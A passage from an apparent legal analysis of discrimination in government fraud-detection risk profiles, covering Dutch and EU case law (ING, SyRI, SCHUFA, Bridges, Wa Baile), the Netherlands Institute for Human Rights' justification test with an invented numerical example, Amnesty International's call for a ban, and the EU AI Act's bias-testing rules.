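ING's method was enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, so the customers did not need to count blocked payments. Most people on the sanctions lists have names that do not sound Dutch, so a search for similar names will stop payments involving people of foreign origin more often. ING never explained the blocks to the customers, but its requests for the relatives' details made it fairly clear that the names were the reason. A person whom a fraud model has selected for a home visit gets no similar indication of why they were selected.

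ING did not dispute that its screening led to many unjustified blocks, so its defence depended on justifying the screening. The Institute accepted the screening's aim and accepted that the screening helped to achieve it, although ING had no figures on how many payments it had rightly stopped. Van Praag (2024) finds this strange in *Sanctiecontroles*, a Dutch law journal article, and the criticism is fair. Once the burden of proof has shifted, missing evidence of effectiveness should count against the defendant, as the Institute's 2025 framework requires for risk profiles.

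The customers proposed that ING question people only if further information made a match more likely. ING replied that it almost never has such information, because the people named are usually not its customers. The Institute found this understandable given the strict supervision of banks, but ING's defence failed on proportionality. The unjustified blocks fell mainly on customers of non-Dutch origin, who need their accounts to take part in society, and ING had not explained the blocks to the two customers. ING argued that enforcing sanctions mattered more than the inconvenience to individuals, but it could not show that it had given enough weight to the interests of those customers.

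Van Praag blames the legislature more than the bank. Finance ministry guidance accepts almost no remaining risk of a prohibited payment, so ING had to choose between satisfying the regulator and satisfying the Institute. That explains the number of blocks but not ING's refusal to explain them, since no rule required it to refuse and its own policy was to ask for the same details only once. The Institute had reached the opposite conclusion in a 2023 case decided by a single member. In 2025 ING apologised and said it would ask fewer questions and communicate better (DutchNews.nl, 2025).

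According to van Praag, the Institute found that De Volksbank had discriminated because the bank could not explain why a payment to the Palestinian territories had failed. An authority that cannot reconstruct why its model flagged someone runs the same risk. Under the Institute's framework, an authority that cannot explain a selection made by a self-learning algorithm cannot justify it either.

### The secret model in the SyRI case

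Claimants won their case against the Dutch government system SyRI (System Risk Indication) without proving any unequal effect. The law allowed authorities to link 17 categories of personal data, including work, benefits, tax and housing data, to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. Software compared the linked files with a risk model. The social affairs ministry's inspectorate then examined the matches and sent the participating authorities reports on people it considered worth investigating.

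Civil-society organisations and two writers sued the State, and the Hague District Court ruled in February 2020 that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in the European Convention. The State had refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators because people could then adapt their behaviour. It said the model was a simple decision tree, not a self-learning system, but the court could not check this. The court accepted that the government may use new technology against fraud, but found the legislation too opaque and too hard to verify to strike a fair balance with privacy.

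The court considered discrimination in its reasoning but did not make it a separate ground for its decision. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts. Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, criticised this practice in a submission to the court. The judges recognised a risk that the system would make connections based on low income or a migration background. Without access to the model and its indicators, they could not assess whether the State had sufficiently reduced that risk.

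Privacy law made the claimants' task easier. Linking personal data on this scale interferes with private life whichever group it affects, so the State had to justify the system from the start. In a discrimination case, the claimants would first have had to raise a presumption of discrimination, although the choice of districts might have been enough for that. But because they won on privacy, nobody learned whether SyRI selected people with a migration background more often. The State did not appeal, and the model remained secret.

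### When a risk score is an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts wholly automated decisions only if they have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way. An authority may try to avoid the article by arguing that its model only advises and that an official decides.

The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked the agency how it had calculated her score. It gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise borrowers would have no protection, because the lender does not know how the score was calculated and the agency would deny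 having decided anything.

The judgment fits cases where one body scores people and another acts on the scores. If a national agency sends municipalities a list of high-risk recipients and they investigate nearly everyone on it, producing the list may already be the decision. When a single authority does both, its decision to investigate is automated if it refers everyone above a cut-off, as Lighthouse Reports said happened in Rotterdam. The argument that the decision is automated is weaker if an employee reads the files and regularly drops some of them, but not if the employee approves the list unread.

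It is less clear whether selection for a check affects people significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The lender in *SCHUFA* refused a loan, whereas a check only gathers facts, and an official decides about the benefit later. In the SyRI case, the Hague court thought a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life, but it left open whether Article 22 applied. The article probably covers a score that automatically leads to a home visit or a freeze on payments, but probably not one that leads to a comparison of registers the person doesn't notice. Discrimination law has no such threshold, since a higher chance of selection is already a disadvantage.

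The Institute's view that wholly automated profiling is always unlawful is stricter than the regulation. Article 22 allows automated decisions if a statute authorises them and contains suitable safeguards, and the preamble gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as an example. But Dutch law's general exception for public tasks excludes decisions based on profiling, so a Dutch authority would need a more specific statute. The Institute notes that *SCHUFA* raises the question of how explicit such a statute must be, on which the Dutch data protection authority advised the finance ministry in 2024.

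### Explaining the logic of a score

People subject to an automated decision have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, which then claimed its method was a trade secret.

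The Court held that the company must explain, in an understandable form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Providing a formula, an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough. It may be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the company relies on a trade secret, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she may see. Austria could not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

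The same procedure would have suited SyRI, because judges could have examined the model without publishing it. The procedure would also prevent an authority from using its software supplier as an excuse to withhold information. But the right to this explanation depends on Article 22, so someone whose preselection falls outside that article cannot rely on it. The regulation also allows states to pass laws restricting access to protect taxation, social security or inspections, if the restrictions are necessary and proportionate.

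Where the right does apply, it can give claimants the fact they usually lack. A welfare recipient might learn that the model would not have selected them if their Dutch language score had been better, and this could be enough to shift the burden of proof.

To find out how often a model selects each group, claimants depend on the authority's own monitoring or on a body that can demand data, as the Institute did in its childcare-benefit study. An explanation of one person's result does not show these rates, and neither does the published code, though campaigners in France used the source code of a family-benefits algorithm to work out which households it scored highest.

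## When unequal selection can be justified

If an authority cannot refute a presumption of indirect discrimination, it has to justify the way it selects people. Under the European test for risk profiles, which the Institute has set out in four steps, the profile must serve a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it, be necessary, and be proportionate. The authority must prove all four, and a profile that fails any of them is unlawful. Profiles that use ethnic origin directly cannot be justified under this test.

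### The aim

Few profiles fail because of their aim. The Institute checks whether the law permits the aim, whether the authority has the power to enforce the rule concerned, and whether there is a real need to enforce it. A profile meant to harass a minority would fail, but enforcing the law is an ordinary task of government.

The Institute also expects an authority to record, before it starts using a profile, which rules it wants to enforce and what it hopes to achieve. The record matters later because the evidence has to fit the aim. Suppose a welfare office says it wants to stop fraud, which requires intent, but counts every mistake on a form as a success. Its figures show only how well the profile finds mistakes. The office could change its aim to correcting wrong payments, so that honest mistakes counted too, but home visits would then be harder to defend.

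### Suitability and the random control sample

To prove that a profile is suitable, an authority must show that the profile helps find more breaches than random checks alone would. The Institute considers a profile without a demonstrable benefit unlawful even if it affects every ethnic group equally. It wants authorities to begin with a trial period without sanctions and to keep measuring the benefit afterwards in case it disappears.

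The hypothetical benefits authority investigated 5,000 of its 100,000 claimants and found 564 breaches, a hit rate of 11.3 per cent. Suppose it also investigates a random sample of claimants in the same way and finds breaches in 6 per cent of cases. (The earlier comparison of fairness measures assumed an overall rate of 4 per cent.) At 6 per cent, 5,000 random checks would have found about 300 breaches, so the profile found about 264 more.

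The control sample has to be large enough to show that the profile does better than random selection. If the authority drew 1,000 people at random and found 60 breaches, the true rate probably lies between about 4.7 and 7.6 per cent, well below the profile's 11.3 per cent. If it drew 100 people and found 6 breaches, the true rate could be from about 3 to 12.5 per cent, and the authority could not rule out that its profile does no better than random selection. Investigators should also not know which files the profile selected. If they search those files harder, they will find more breaches in them even if the profile doesn't work.

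A profile can outperform random checks even if one of its criteria contributes nothing, so the Institute wants each criterion measured separately. But measuring a criterion in isolation can mislead. Suppose claimants who recently moved house break the rule more often than average, but nearly all the rule-breakers among them also have irregular earnings, which the profile already uses. Moving house then looks like a good predictor, but adding it to the profile finds hardly anyone new. A better test compares the full profile with the same profile without that criterion, using the same number of checks.

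### Necessity and the less unequal alternative

The same comparison provides the main evidence on necessity. For example, if the authority drops one criterion and again selects 5,000 people, the hit rate might fall from 11.3 to 10.4 per cent and the selection ratio between groups A and B from 2.25 to 1.3.

| For 5,000 checks | Random selection | Original profile | Profile without the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
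| Breaches found | 300 | 564 | 520 |
| Hit rate | 6% | 11.3% | 10.4% |
| People checked in group A (20,000) | 1,000 | 1,800 | about 1,230 |
| People checked in group B (80,000) | 4,000 | 3,200 | about 3,770 |
| Selection ratio | 1 | 2.25 | 1.3 |

The original profile fails the necessity test in the Institute's framework because the shorter profile is a reasonable alternative. Under that framework, an alternative is reasonable if it helps to achieve the aim, the authority can afford it and carry it out, and it has no other serious drawback. It can cost marginally more or work slightly less well. The shorter profile finds 92 per cent as many breaches and spares about 570 members of group A an investigation. To find the 44 missing breaches, the authority would need about 420 extra checks (an increase of some 8 per cent), or slightly more if the next people in line have lower scores.

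The Institute does not put a number on "marginally", and the answer would be less clear if the shorter profile had found only 400 breaches. The authority could then argue that it was losing more than a quarter of its results, and the dispute would be about proportionality. Random selection is not a reasonable alternative here, because it finds only about half as many breaches as the original profile. The shorter profile does not pass automatically either, because it still selects group A more often, so the authority must also look for better alternatives to it.

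An authority can't calculate the 10.4 per cent from its existing files, because the shorter profile selects some people whom the original did not, and nobody has checked whether they broke the rule. The control sample is little help, since the shorter profile would select only about 50 of 1,000 people drawn at random. The authority has to try the shorter profile, for instance by using each profile to select half of a year's checks. Even then, if the two hit rates came from separate sets of 5,000 investigations, they would be only about 1.4 standard errors apart, and the authority could not be confident that the disputed criterion helped.

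### Proportionality

An authority that has a suitable profile and no reasonable alternative must still show that the benefit outweighs the harm. The Institute wants it to consider:

- how many more breaches the profile finds than random checks do;
- how much more often the profile affects particular groups;
- how intrusive the check is;
- how likely the selection is to stigmatise a group;
- how important the rule is;
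- what would happen if the authority relied on random checks alone.

The Institute considers preventing an attack or a killing more important than detecting welfare fraud, and it gives little weight to formal breaches that do little damage to society. It regards a home visit, a body search or an arrest in public as very burdensome. Comparing registers without the person's knowledge may be less burdensome, but the authority must then take the invasion of privacy into account.

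These factors do not add up to a score, and the Institute warns against treating them as a checklist. It gives ethnic equality so much weight that it expects profiles with a substantial indirect effect to be very hard to justify. A selection ratio of 1.3 might be defensible if the authority compared registers and recovered large sums, but it would be much harder to defend if the authority sent investigators into people's homes to look for small errors. In either case the authority needs a substantive reason for using the criterion, because the Institute does not allow authorities to use a neutral criterion to get around the ban on direct distinctions.

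### Benefit checks before the Central Appeals Tribunal

Dutch courts were judging risk profiles long before the Institute published this framework. One group of cases concerns municipalities that looked for undeclared foreign property among welfare recipients, who may own assets only up to a limit.

The town of Almelo had agreed with the social affairs ministry to carry out four themed checks a year, one of them on foreign assets. For that check, it started with benefit recipients who had a foreign nationality or had been born or lived abroad, or whose parents had. It narrowed this group by holiday behaviour or indications of fraud, then concentrated on 238 people with ties to Turkey, of whom 172 had Dutch nationality. It finally investigated 20 recipients, all Turkish nationals. A Turkish law firm found that the man in one couple had owned a building plot since 1995, and a local estate agent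 valued it at €23,000. The couple confirmed owning it, and Almelo withdrew their benefit.

The Central Appeals Tribunal (Centrale Raad van Beroep, 2017), the highest Dutch court for social security, ruled against the town of Almelo. It repeated its position from two April 2015 judgments that a municipality may in principle use risk profiles, for reasons of effectiveness, efficiency and cost, and because combating benefit misuse is important. Experience with groups of recipients, together with objective criteria, could even justify limiting checks to all recipients of non-Dutch origin who were of a certain age and had certain holiday habits. But Almelo had investigated only people of Turkish origin or nationality, for which it needed very weighty reasons.

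Almelo said it had a reliable partner in Turkey, many Turkish recipients, and earlier investigations that had found hidden assets relatively often among people with ties to Turkey. The town also claimed that it could investigate property only in Turkey, but the Tribunal considered this an unsupported assumption and noted that the town's recipients included many other nationalities. The town could not say how many people of each nationality had remained after each step, and it had not extended this themed check to people with ties to other countries. A few months later, the junior social affairs minister also weakened Almelo's argument by telling a member of the lower house of parliament, in written answers, that asset investigations ran smoothly in most countries (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Peters (CDA)*, 2018).

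The couple won even though the investigation had found the plot and they had admitted owning it. The Tribunal excluded the findings from Turkey and the interview that followed, but it did not bar a new investigation. It pointed out that the couple had since submitted their own valuation of the land, which gave the town a lawful starting point. Finding assets therefore does not justify a discriminatory selection afterwards, though the claimant can still be lawfully checked.

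The Tribunal also applied this scrutiny to sex. According to VNG's *Jurisprudentie november 2017* (2017), a digest of case law by the association of Dutch municipalities, one municipality had investigated single men aged 55 and over and withdrawn a recipient's benefit. The municipality based its selection on past experience of fraud that nobody could verify, and the Tribunal overturned the lower court's decision. In both cases the authority lost because it could not document its reasons, which is easier to establish than whether its profile worked.

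The Tweede Kamer document said that municipalities could use "a country of origin other than the Netherlands" as a criterion but could not investigate one nationality alone. That advice is no longer safe, because the Institute's 2025 framework lists foreign origin and migration background as direct distinctions on the ground of race. A profile of this kind would therefore fail regardless of its effectiveness. The older position also had the odd result that a municipality improved its case by targeting more minorities at once. The Institute still cites the Tribunal's judgments for the general point that risk profiling is lawful, but those judgments also accepted origin as a criterion, which conflicts with the Institute's framework.

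### Passenger data and self-learning systems

The EU's Court of Justice examined a much larger profiling system in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit in each member state. The unit compares the data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to identify people unknown to the authorities who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official must review each match. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The case was mainly about privacy and data protection, but here too the Court had to decide whether the profiling was suitable and necessary.

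In 2018 and 2019, individual review showed that the automated comparison had been wrong about at least five of every six people it identified. The Court accepted that these errors limited the system's suitability, but did not consider it unsuitable, because it had also identified passengers who posed a real risk. The Court required the authorities to review the criteria regularly to minimise false matches, and to choose criteria that take account of circumstances both for and against a passenger.

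The invented authority's rate of fruitless checks, 89 per cent, is not much worse than the rate of false matches in passenger data, but the burdens differ. An official can dismiss a false match before the police do anything, whereas the 89 per cent are people who have already been investigated, perhaps with a home visit. Preventing terrorism also carries more weight than correcting benefit errors in the balance of interests.

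The Court also held that selection criteria must not put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage in practice, even if the criteria are neutrally worded. Read literally, this leaves no room for justifying a disparity, although the Court may have been describing indirect discrimination in shorthand.

The Court held that criteria are not "pre-determined" if a self-learning system can change them, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It added that people may be unable to find out why such a system selected them, which could deprive them of an effective remedy against discrimination. The Institute similarly forbids authorities to use algorithm-generated criteria that nobody at the authority has chosen and evaluated.

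The Court was interpreting one directive, so its ruling does not automatically apply to welfare models. The ban on systems that change themselves also might not cover a model such as Rotterdam's, if its 500 decision trees stayed the same between training rounds and staff reviewed each new version. The Court's concern about opacity is more relevant to such a model, but opacity is a matter of degree, as Lighthouse Reports' experiment with the language inputs showed.

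### Amnesty International's case for a ban

Amnesty International argues that no profile used in law enforcement, migration or social security can pass the justification test. Its June 2026 report, *Automating Suspicion*, draws on 133 academic publications and more than a decade of research into actual systems. The report proposes a ban that would cover even simple rule-based profiles and systems in which a human makes the final decision. It argues mainly that nobody can measure a person's risk, that accurate predictions do not make effective policy, that profiles judge people by their group, and that statistics cannot prove the absence of discrimination.

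Amnesty points out that nobody can observe a person's risk of committing fraud, so authorities use substitutes such as mistakes on a claim form. Amnesty also objects to treating random samples as ground truth for building profiles, and considers human behaviour too complex to predict.

The criticism of substitutes is sound, and it applies to Rotterdam, which labelled unintentional breaches as fraud. But to allocate checks, an authority needs to know how often people with a certain score have broken a rule, not any individual's risk. It can measure this by checking some of them at random. The difficulty of predicting human behaviour also matters less when the breach has already taken place, since whether a claimant owns an undeclared plot of land, for example, is a question of fact. Random checks still record only what investigators can find. If a municipality can search the land register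 in Turkey but not in other countries, even a perfectly random sample will make recipients with ties to Turkey look worse.

Amnesty also considers a correlation meaningless unless researchers have ruled out that it is spurious. This is too strict, because a criterion that keeps predicting breaches in new random samples helps to locate them, whatever the cause. However, a correlation that nobody understands may disappear without warning, and the authority cannot use it to explain to a claimant why the criterion is relevant.

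Amnesty International considers comparing an algorithm with random selection a shallow measure of effectiveness. It wants authorities to define the social benefit they seek, explain how predictions would produce it, and show that the benefit has occurred. It cites predictive policing, which has not reduced crime according to the research it reviewed.

Whether this argument succeeds depends on the aim. If a benefits office wants to correct wrong payments, each error it finds serves that aim, so the comparison with random checks is relevant evidence. If it wants to deter fraud, a high hit rate does not show that fewer people commit it. Amnesty's point about costs applies in both cases. If a profile finds 264 additional breaches of €30 each, the resulting investigations, appeals and hardship may outweigh the money recovered, and the hit rate does not show this. The Institute's test can account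 for these effects under proportionality, but only if the authority records the amounts involved as well as the number of breaches.

Risk profiles select people for checks because they resemble past offenders. Amnesty calls this stereotyping, since the authority treats them as suspects although most have done nothing wrong. The invented profile selected 5,000 people, of whom 4,436 had not broken the rule. Amnesty argues that human review before a sanction does not solve the problem, because the unequal treatment has already happened by then.

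The Institute agrees that selection is itself a disadvantage and that people can experience a check as an accusation. But random selection would have led to 4,700 fruitless checks, more than the profile did. The objection is therefore less about how many innocent people are checked than about which people are checked, and whether they were picked at random or for their characteristics. The law already addresses the unequal distribution through proportionality. The objection to being singled out remains even if a profile affects all ethnic groups equally, but it would also apply to the Dutch tax administration's extra checks on first-time claims for home-related deductions, which few people would call degrading. Amnesty limits its ban to areas where a check can have severe consequences, which suggests that its conclusion depends more on the severity of the harm than on the use of group characteristics.

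Amnesty International argues that removing ethnicity or postcode from a model doesn't remove bias, because spending patterns, living arrangements and missed medical appointments carry much of the same information. It regards fairness measures as a distraction that delays bans.

Statistics can show that a particular group faces no higher selection rate, and that a change has reduced a disparity. In the invented example, dropping one criterion eliminated most of the gap. But no single figure can prove a profile fair, because fairness measures conflict with one another and an overall rate can hide a disparity within a group. To justify a profile, the authority has to answer for the disparities that it can find or that a claimant has shown. It does not have to prove that the profile is free of discrimination in every respect.

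Amnesty's report raises another problem that the four-step test misses. Authorities tend to direct intrusive monitoring at poor and marginalised people and largely spare the privileged. An audit of a welfare profile compares welfare recipients with each other, so it cannot show whether the state investigates them more harshly than, say, wealthy taxpayers.

### Whether the law should prohibit profiling

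The Institute argues that the law contains no general ban, citing the Dutch judgments and *Fernandes de Oliveira v. Portugal* (2019), a case about psychiatric care. In that case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of risk indicators to decide whether a patient needed preventive measures. The analogy is limited because the indicators were meant to protect the patient. Amnesty International, by contrast, infers from a long list of discriminatory systems that the method itself must discriminate. The list is good evidence that authorities often fail the test, but it does not prove that every profile must.

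Authorities justify unequal selection largely by its lower cost. In the Tweede Kamer document, the Dutch government argued that municipalities need not investigate all recipients, or all in the same way, because investigations are expensive and preventing fraud is important. It added that confidence in social benefits depends on their going only to those entitled to them. Another argument is that profiling spares people who follow the rules from unnecessary checks. Amnesty rejects the argument from scarce resources as an unsupported assumption that treats poverty as a problem of efficiency.

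In the invented example, the authority would need 9,400 random checks to find 564 breaches, the number the original profile finds with 5,000. Random selection would treat the groups equally and probably reduce the stigma for group A, but it would not reduce the number of checks in that group. About 1,880 of its members would be checked, slightly more than the 1,800 under the original profile, and the number checked in group B would more than double. If the authority instead kept to 5,000 checks, random selection would check only 1,000 members of group A but find 264 fewer breaches. If the authority insists on finding 564 breaches, the shorter profile is better for group A than either random selection or the original profile, since it would need about 1,330 checks in that group.

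A legislature could still choose a ban. The Institute itself calls for extreme restraint, and a clear prohibition is easier to enforce than a test that depends on figures many authorities have never collected. Under Amnesty's definition, authorities could continue to follow up concrete evidence against an individual, such as a payslip that contradicts a benefit claim, and could check people at random. They would have to accept more checks on people who follow the rules, or more undetected errors.

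## The duty to test for unequal effects, and the data this needs

To justify a profile, an authority has to know how unequally the profile selects people, and many authorities have never measured this. Complaints are a poor way to find out, because people under investigation see only their own cases. The Institute therefore holds that an authority must examine its profiles before anyone complains or sues. It calls this a duty of care, which requires an authority to do what it can to prevent discrimination if it knows or should have known of the risk.

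The duty is based on binding law, namely the UN race convention and the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which requires states to use all available means against racial discrimination. In the Institute's view, an authority can breach the ban on discrimination by neglecting its duty of care.

### Screening, warnings and statistics

Before using a profile, an authority should compare each criterion with the Institute's list of proxies, the same list that can spare a claimant from producing figures. The list gives a reason for each entry, for example:

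| Criterion | Why it can stand in for origin |
|---|---|
| Type of further education | Students in vocational education more often have a migration background |
| Family composition | Families with a migration background are larger on average |
| Donation to a mosque | It points to a religion and, through that, to a migration background |
| Spelling of a name | Certain letter combinations, or many vowels, are more common in some groups |
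| Country on a number plate | It correlates with the driver's nationality, though a car and its driver can come from different countries |

The list of proxies is incomplete, and the Institute expects authorities to recognise others themselves. Correlations can also weaken over time, for instance as people with a migration background catch up in education and income, so one comparison is not enough. Screening can still miss a proxy that nobody recognises, such as distance from the parental address in the student-grant profile.

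While a profile is in use, the authority must also collect and review warnings that the profile may discriminate. The education agency and the tax administration both had such warnings internally at an early stage, and neither followed them up. Many agencies already review fraud reports regularly, and the Institute wants them to discuss unequal effects in the same reviews. Staff should record a warning before anyone looks for an innocent explanation, because a plausible one could end the matter before anyone has measured the effects. People outside the agency need an easy way to complain, and an agency that does not take their complaints seriously fails in its duty.

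The Institute also requires periodic statistical checks, but it is less firm about when to do them. It describes a statistical study as useful and necessary when serious warnings remain and the known correlations give no clear answer. That is too late for effects nobody has noticed, because they produce no warnings. An authority that calculated selection rates every year would not have to rely on its staff to notice such effects.

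### Never testing as a breach in itself

British law imposes a general duty of this kind. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination in everything they do. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this duty to software that a police force had bought.

South Wales Police used cameras that scanned faces in public places and compared them with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, challenged the system after the force used it near him on a Cardiff shopping street in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. Researchers had found that some facial-recognition software makes more false matches for women and for people from ethnic minorities. The High Court found no breach of the force's equality duty, since there was no firm evidence that this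 particular software did so. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the police had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias by race or sex.

The force argued that an officer looked at every match before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces, and that this check did not discharge the duty to look into bias beforehand. The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The judges found that understandable, but held that it did not relieve the police of the equality duty, which an authority cannot delegate to a supplier.

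The police also presented figures on the sex and ethnicity of the people the system had matched. These figures lacked a reference population because the force deleted everyone else's faces almost immediately to protect privacy. As a result, nobody could calculate how often the system matched members of each group. The judges accepted that this information was unavailable, but held that the software could still have a bias that needed testing.

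Bridges won this point without proving that the software was biased, so the equality duty is useful to claimants who have no figures. By the same reasoning, a British benefits office that buys a scoring model and relies on the supplier's assurances would probably breach the duty. The duty concerns only procedure, however. An office that tests its model, finds a disparity and considers it seriously could comply with section 149, but it would still have to justify the disparity under the law on indirect discrimination.

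### Preventing and examining racial profiling by officers

*Wa Baile v. Switzerland*, the case in which missing police training helped to shift the burden of proof, extends the duty to checks that officers make without a written profile. In February 2015, police stopped Mohamed Wa Baile, a black Swiss citizen, at Zurich's main station on his way to work. He refused to show his papers, and the authorities fined him for disobeying the officers. An officer said he had suspected Wa Baile of being in the country illegally because Wa Baile had looked away from him.

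The criminal courts upheld the fine. An administrative court later decided that looking away did not justify the check, but left open whether skin colour had been the reason. The European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had breached the Convention because no Swiss court had effectively examined the allegation of discrimination. It also found that the check itself was discriminatory and that Wa Baile had had no effective remedy. The Institute infers from the judgment that states must take active steps to prevent ethnic profiling, including proper training.

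The UN committee that supervises the race convention gives more detailed guidance in its General Recommendation No. 36 (2020), on racial profiling by law enforcement officials. It asks states to collect data on identity checks, traffic stops and border searches, including the ethnic origin of the people checked, the reason for each check and its outcome. States should publish anonymised statistics and discuss them with local communities. Before buying or using a profiling algorithm, they should define its purpose and the safeguards against human-rights violations. The recommendation is not binding, but a claimant can cite it to show what a careful police force would have done.

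Collecting data on the outcome as well as the reason matters because training may have little effect. A 2024 review by the WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, found few methods with proven effects against ethnic profiling by police. The Institute concludes that authorities must develop better methods if theirs turn out not to work.

### What the AI Act requires of public bodies

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. A city that builds and uses its own fraud model is both provider and deployer.

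Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider to examine the training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act specifically mentions systems whose output influences their future input, as when a welfare model is trained on cases it selected. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people concerned. Rotterdam's training file included hardly any young people and would not have met that standard.

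Article 27 requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The assessment must cover:

- how, for how long and how often the authority will use the system;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what specific harm they risk;
- who will oversee the system;
- what the authority will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

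The authority then reports the result to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. This list does not require it to calculate selection rates. An authority could identify a risk of indirect discrimination, describe its complaints procedure and start using the system without knowing how often the system selects each group. Article 10 does not require this calculation either, because it covers the data used to develop a system, not the people officials eventually investigate.

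Haitsma (2025), in *From Risk Regulation to Risk Governance*, found that the Act, data protection law and human rights law all leave public bodies considerable room in how they address discrimination. The Dutch interior ministry, for which Haitsma works as a consultant, is therefore writing practical guidance. Auditors also lack an agreed method. Two audits of the Dutch foreign ministry's visa-screening system used different methods and reached different results.

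These obligations do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The legislators cited delays in technical standards and national supervision. Systems already in use on the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that starts using a model in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years without an impact assessment, although the ban on discrimination would still apply.

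The amendment also changed how equality bodies obtain information. They can ask the market surveillance authority for the documentation that the Act requires, and the authority must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. Equality bodies keep any power they already have to question an authority directly.

### Which risk profiles fall outside the Act

Annex III covers AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It is debatable whether this includes a model that only selects recipients for investigation. The broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because the investigation exists to decide whether to reduce, stop or reclaim the benefit. A welfare office could still argue that the model doesn't evaluate eligibility, since an official does that later. The Institute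 expects most risk profiles to count as high-risk.

An authority that profiles people cannot avoid the Act's high-risk rules by describing its model as preparation for a human decision. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this limit on the exemption to targeted job advertisements, and the same provision governs benefits. The exception for detecting financial fraud does not cover a welfare office either, because it belongs to the entry on credit scoring.

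According to the AI Act's preamble, AI systems that tax and customs authorities use for administrative proceedings do not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems, and Annex III has no separate entry for tax. A model that selects income-tax returns for checking therefore falls outside the high-risk rules, although it can discriminate in the same way as a welfare model. Annex III does list several systems for police and border authorities, including ones that assess the risk posed by people who want to enter the EU.

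Some profiles are not AI in the legal sense. Meding quotes the Act's definition, under which an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A profile in which staff assign fixed points for age, education and address would probably fall outside the definition. In *Rechtsbescherming tegen algoritmische discriminatie in Europa*, a 2025 report for the Council of Europe, Xenidis points out that rule-based systems can still misclassify people and discriminate. The report also finds that authorities seem to use them more widely than AI.

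The boundary is uncertain. The list of system types that the European Parliament and Council added for certification bodies includes expert and knowledge-based systems, so a system is not excluded just because it uses rules. A profile is harder to classify if staff chose the criteria but took the points from a statistical analysis of old cases.

### The law on ethnicity data

An authority can usually test a profile by sex or age with data it already has, but testing by ethnic origin is harder. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion or health, among other things, unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice reads the article broadly. In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian case about declarations of interests, it held that a spouse's name was protected because the name could reveal a person's sexual orientation.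 By the same logic, an auditor who uses surnames to infer people's ethnic origin is processing protected data.

The two exceptions most relevant to audits cover processing for a substantial public interest and processing for statistics and research. Both require a basis in EU or national law. In January 2025 the Institute regarded fighting discrimination as a weighty public interest, but noted a dispute about whether the regulation gave authorities an adequate basis for testing their profiles. It suggested that the legislature might have to act.

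At that time the one clear basis in the AI Act was Article 10(5), which allowed providers of high-risk systems, but not deployers, to process protected data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment replaced it with Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. This article also covers deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of any other AI system. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council call bias detection a substantial public interest and mention risk-scoring tools for permit applications as an example. A tax administration with a machine-learning model can therefore rely on Article 4a even though its model is not high-risk.

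The processing must be strictly necessary, and the same six conditions apply to everyone:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- technical measures limit reuse and protect the data, for example by pseudonymisation;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends;
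- its records explain why it needed the data.

Some of these conditions make audits harder. An authority must delete the data after correcting a bias, so if it wants to check its profile every year, it may have to gather the data again each time. The ban on access by other parties could also prevent the authority from giving the data to an outside auditor, unless the auditor counts as working on its behalf.

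Article 4a permits testing but does not provide the data, so it is of little help to an authority that has never recorded ethnic origin. It expressly does not oblige deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to test. In those cases, an authority's duty to test must come from discrimination law, as in *Bridges*, or from the duty of care that the Institute describes.

The amendment solved the problem the Institute had raised, but only for AI systems, so Article 4a does not cover a simple rule-based profile that falls outside that category. The authority then has to find a basis in national law, and the Institute advises authorities in doubt to consult the data protection authority. This is odd, because a points table with three criteria is much easier to explain and correct than a model with hundreds of inputs, yet the law makes the table harder to test for ethnic bias.

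### Where the figures can come from

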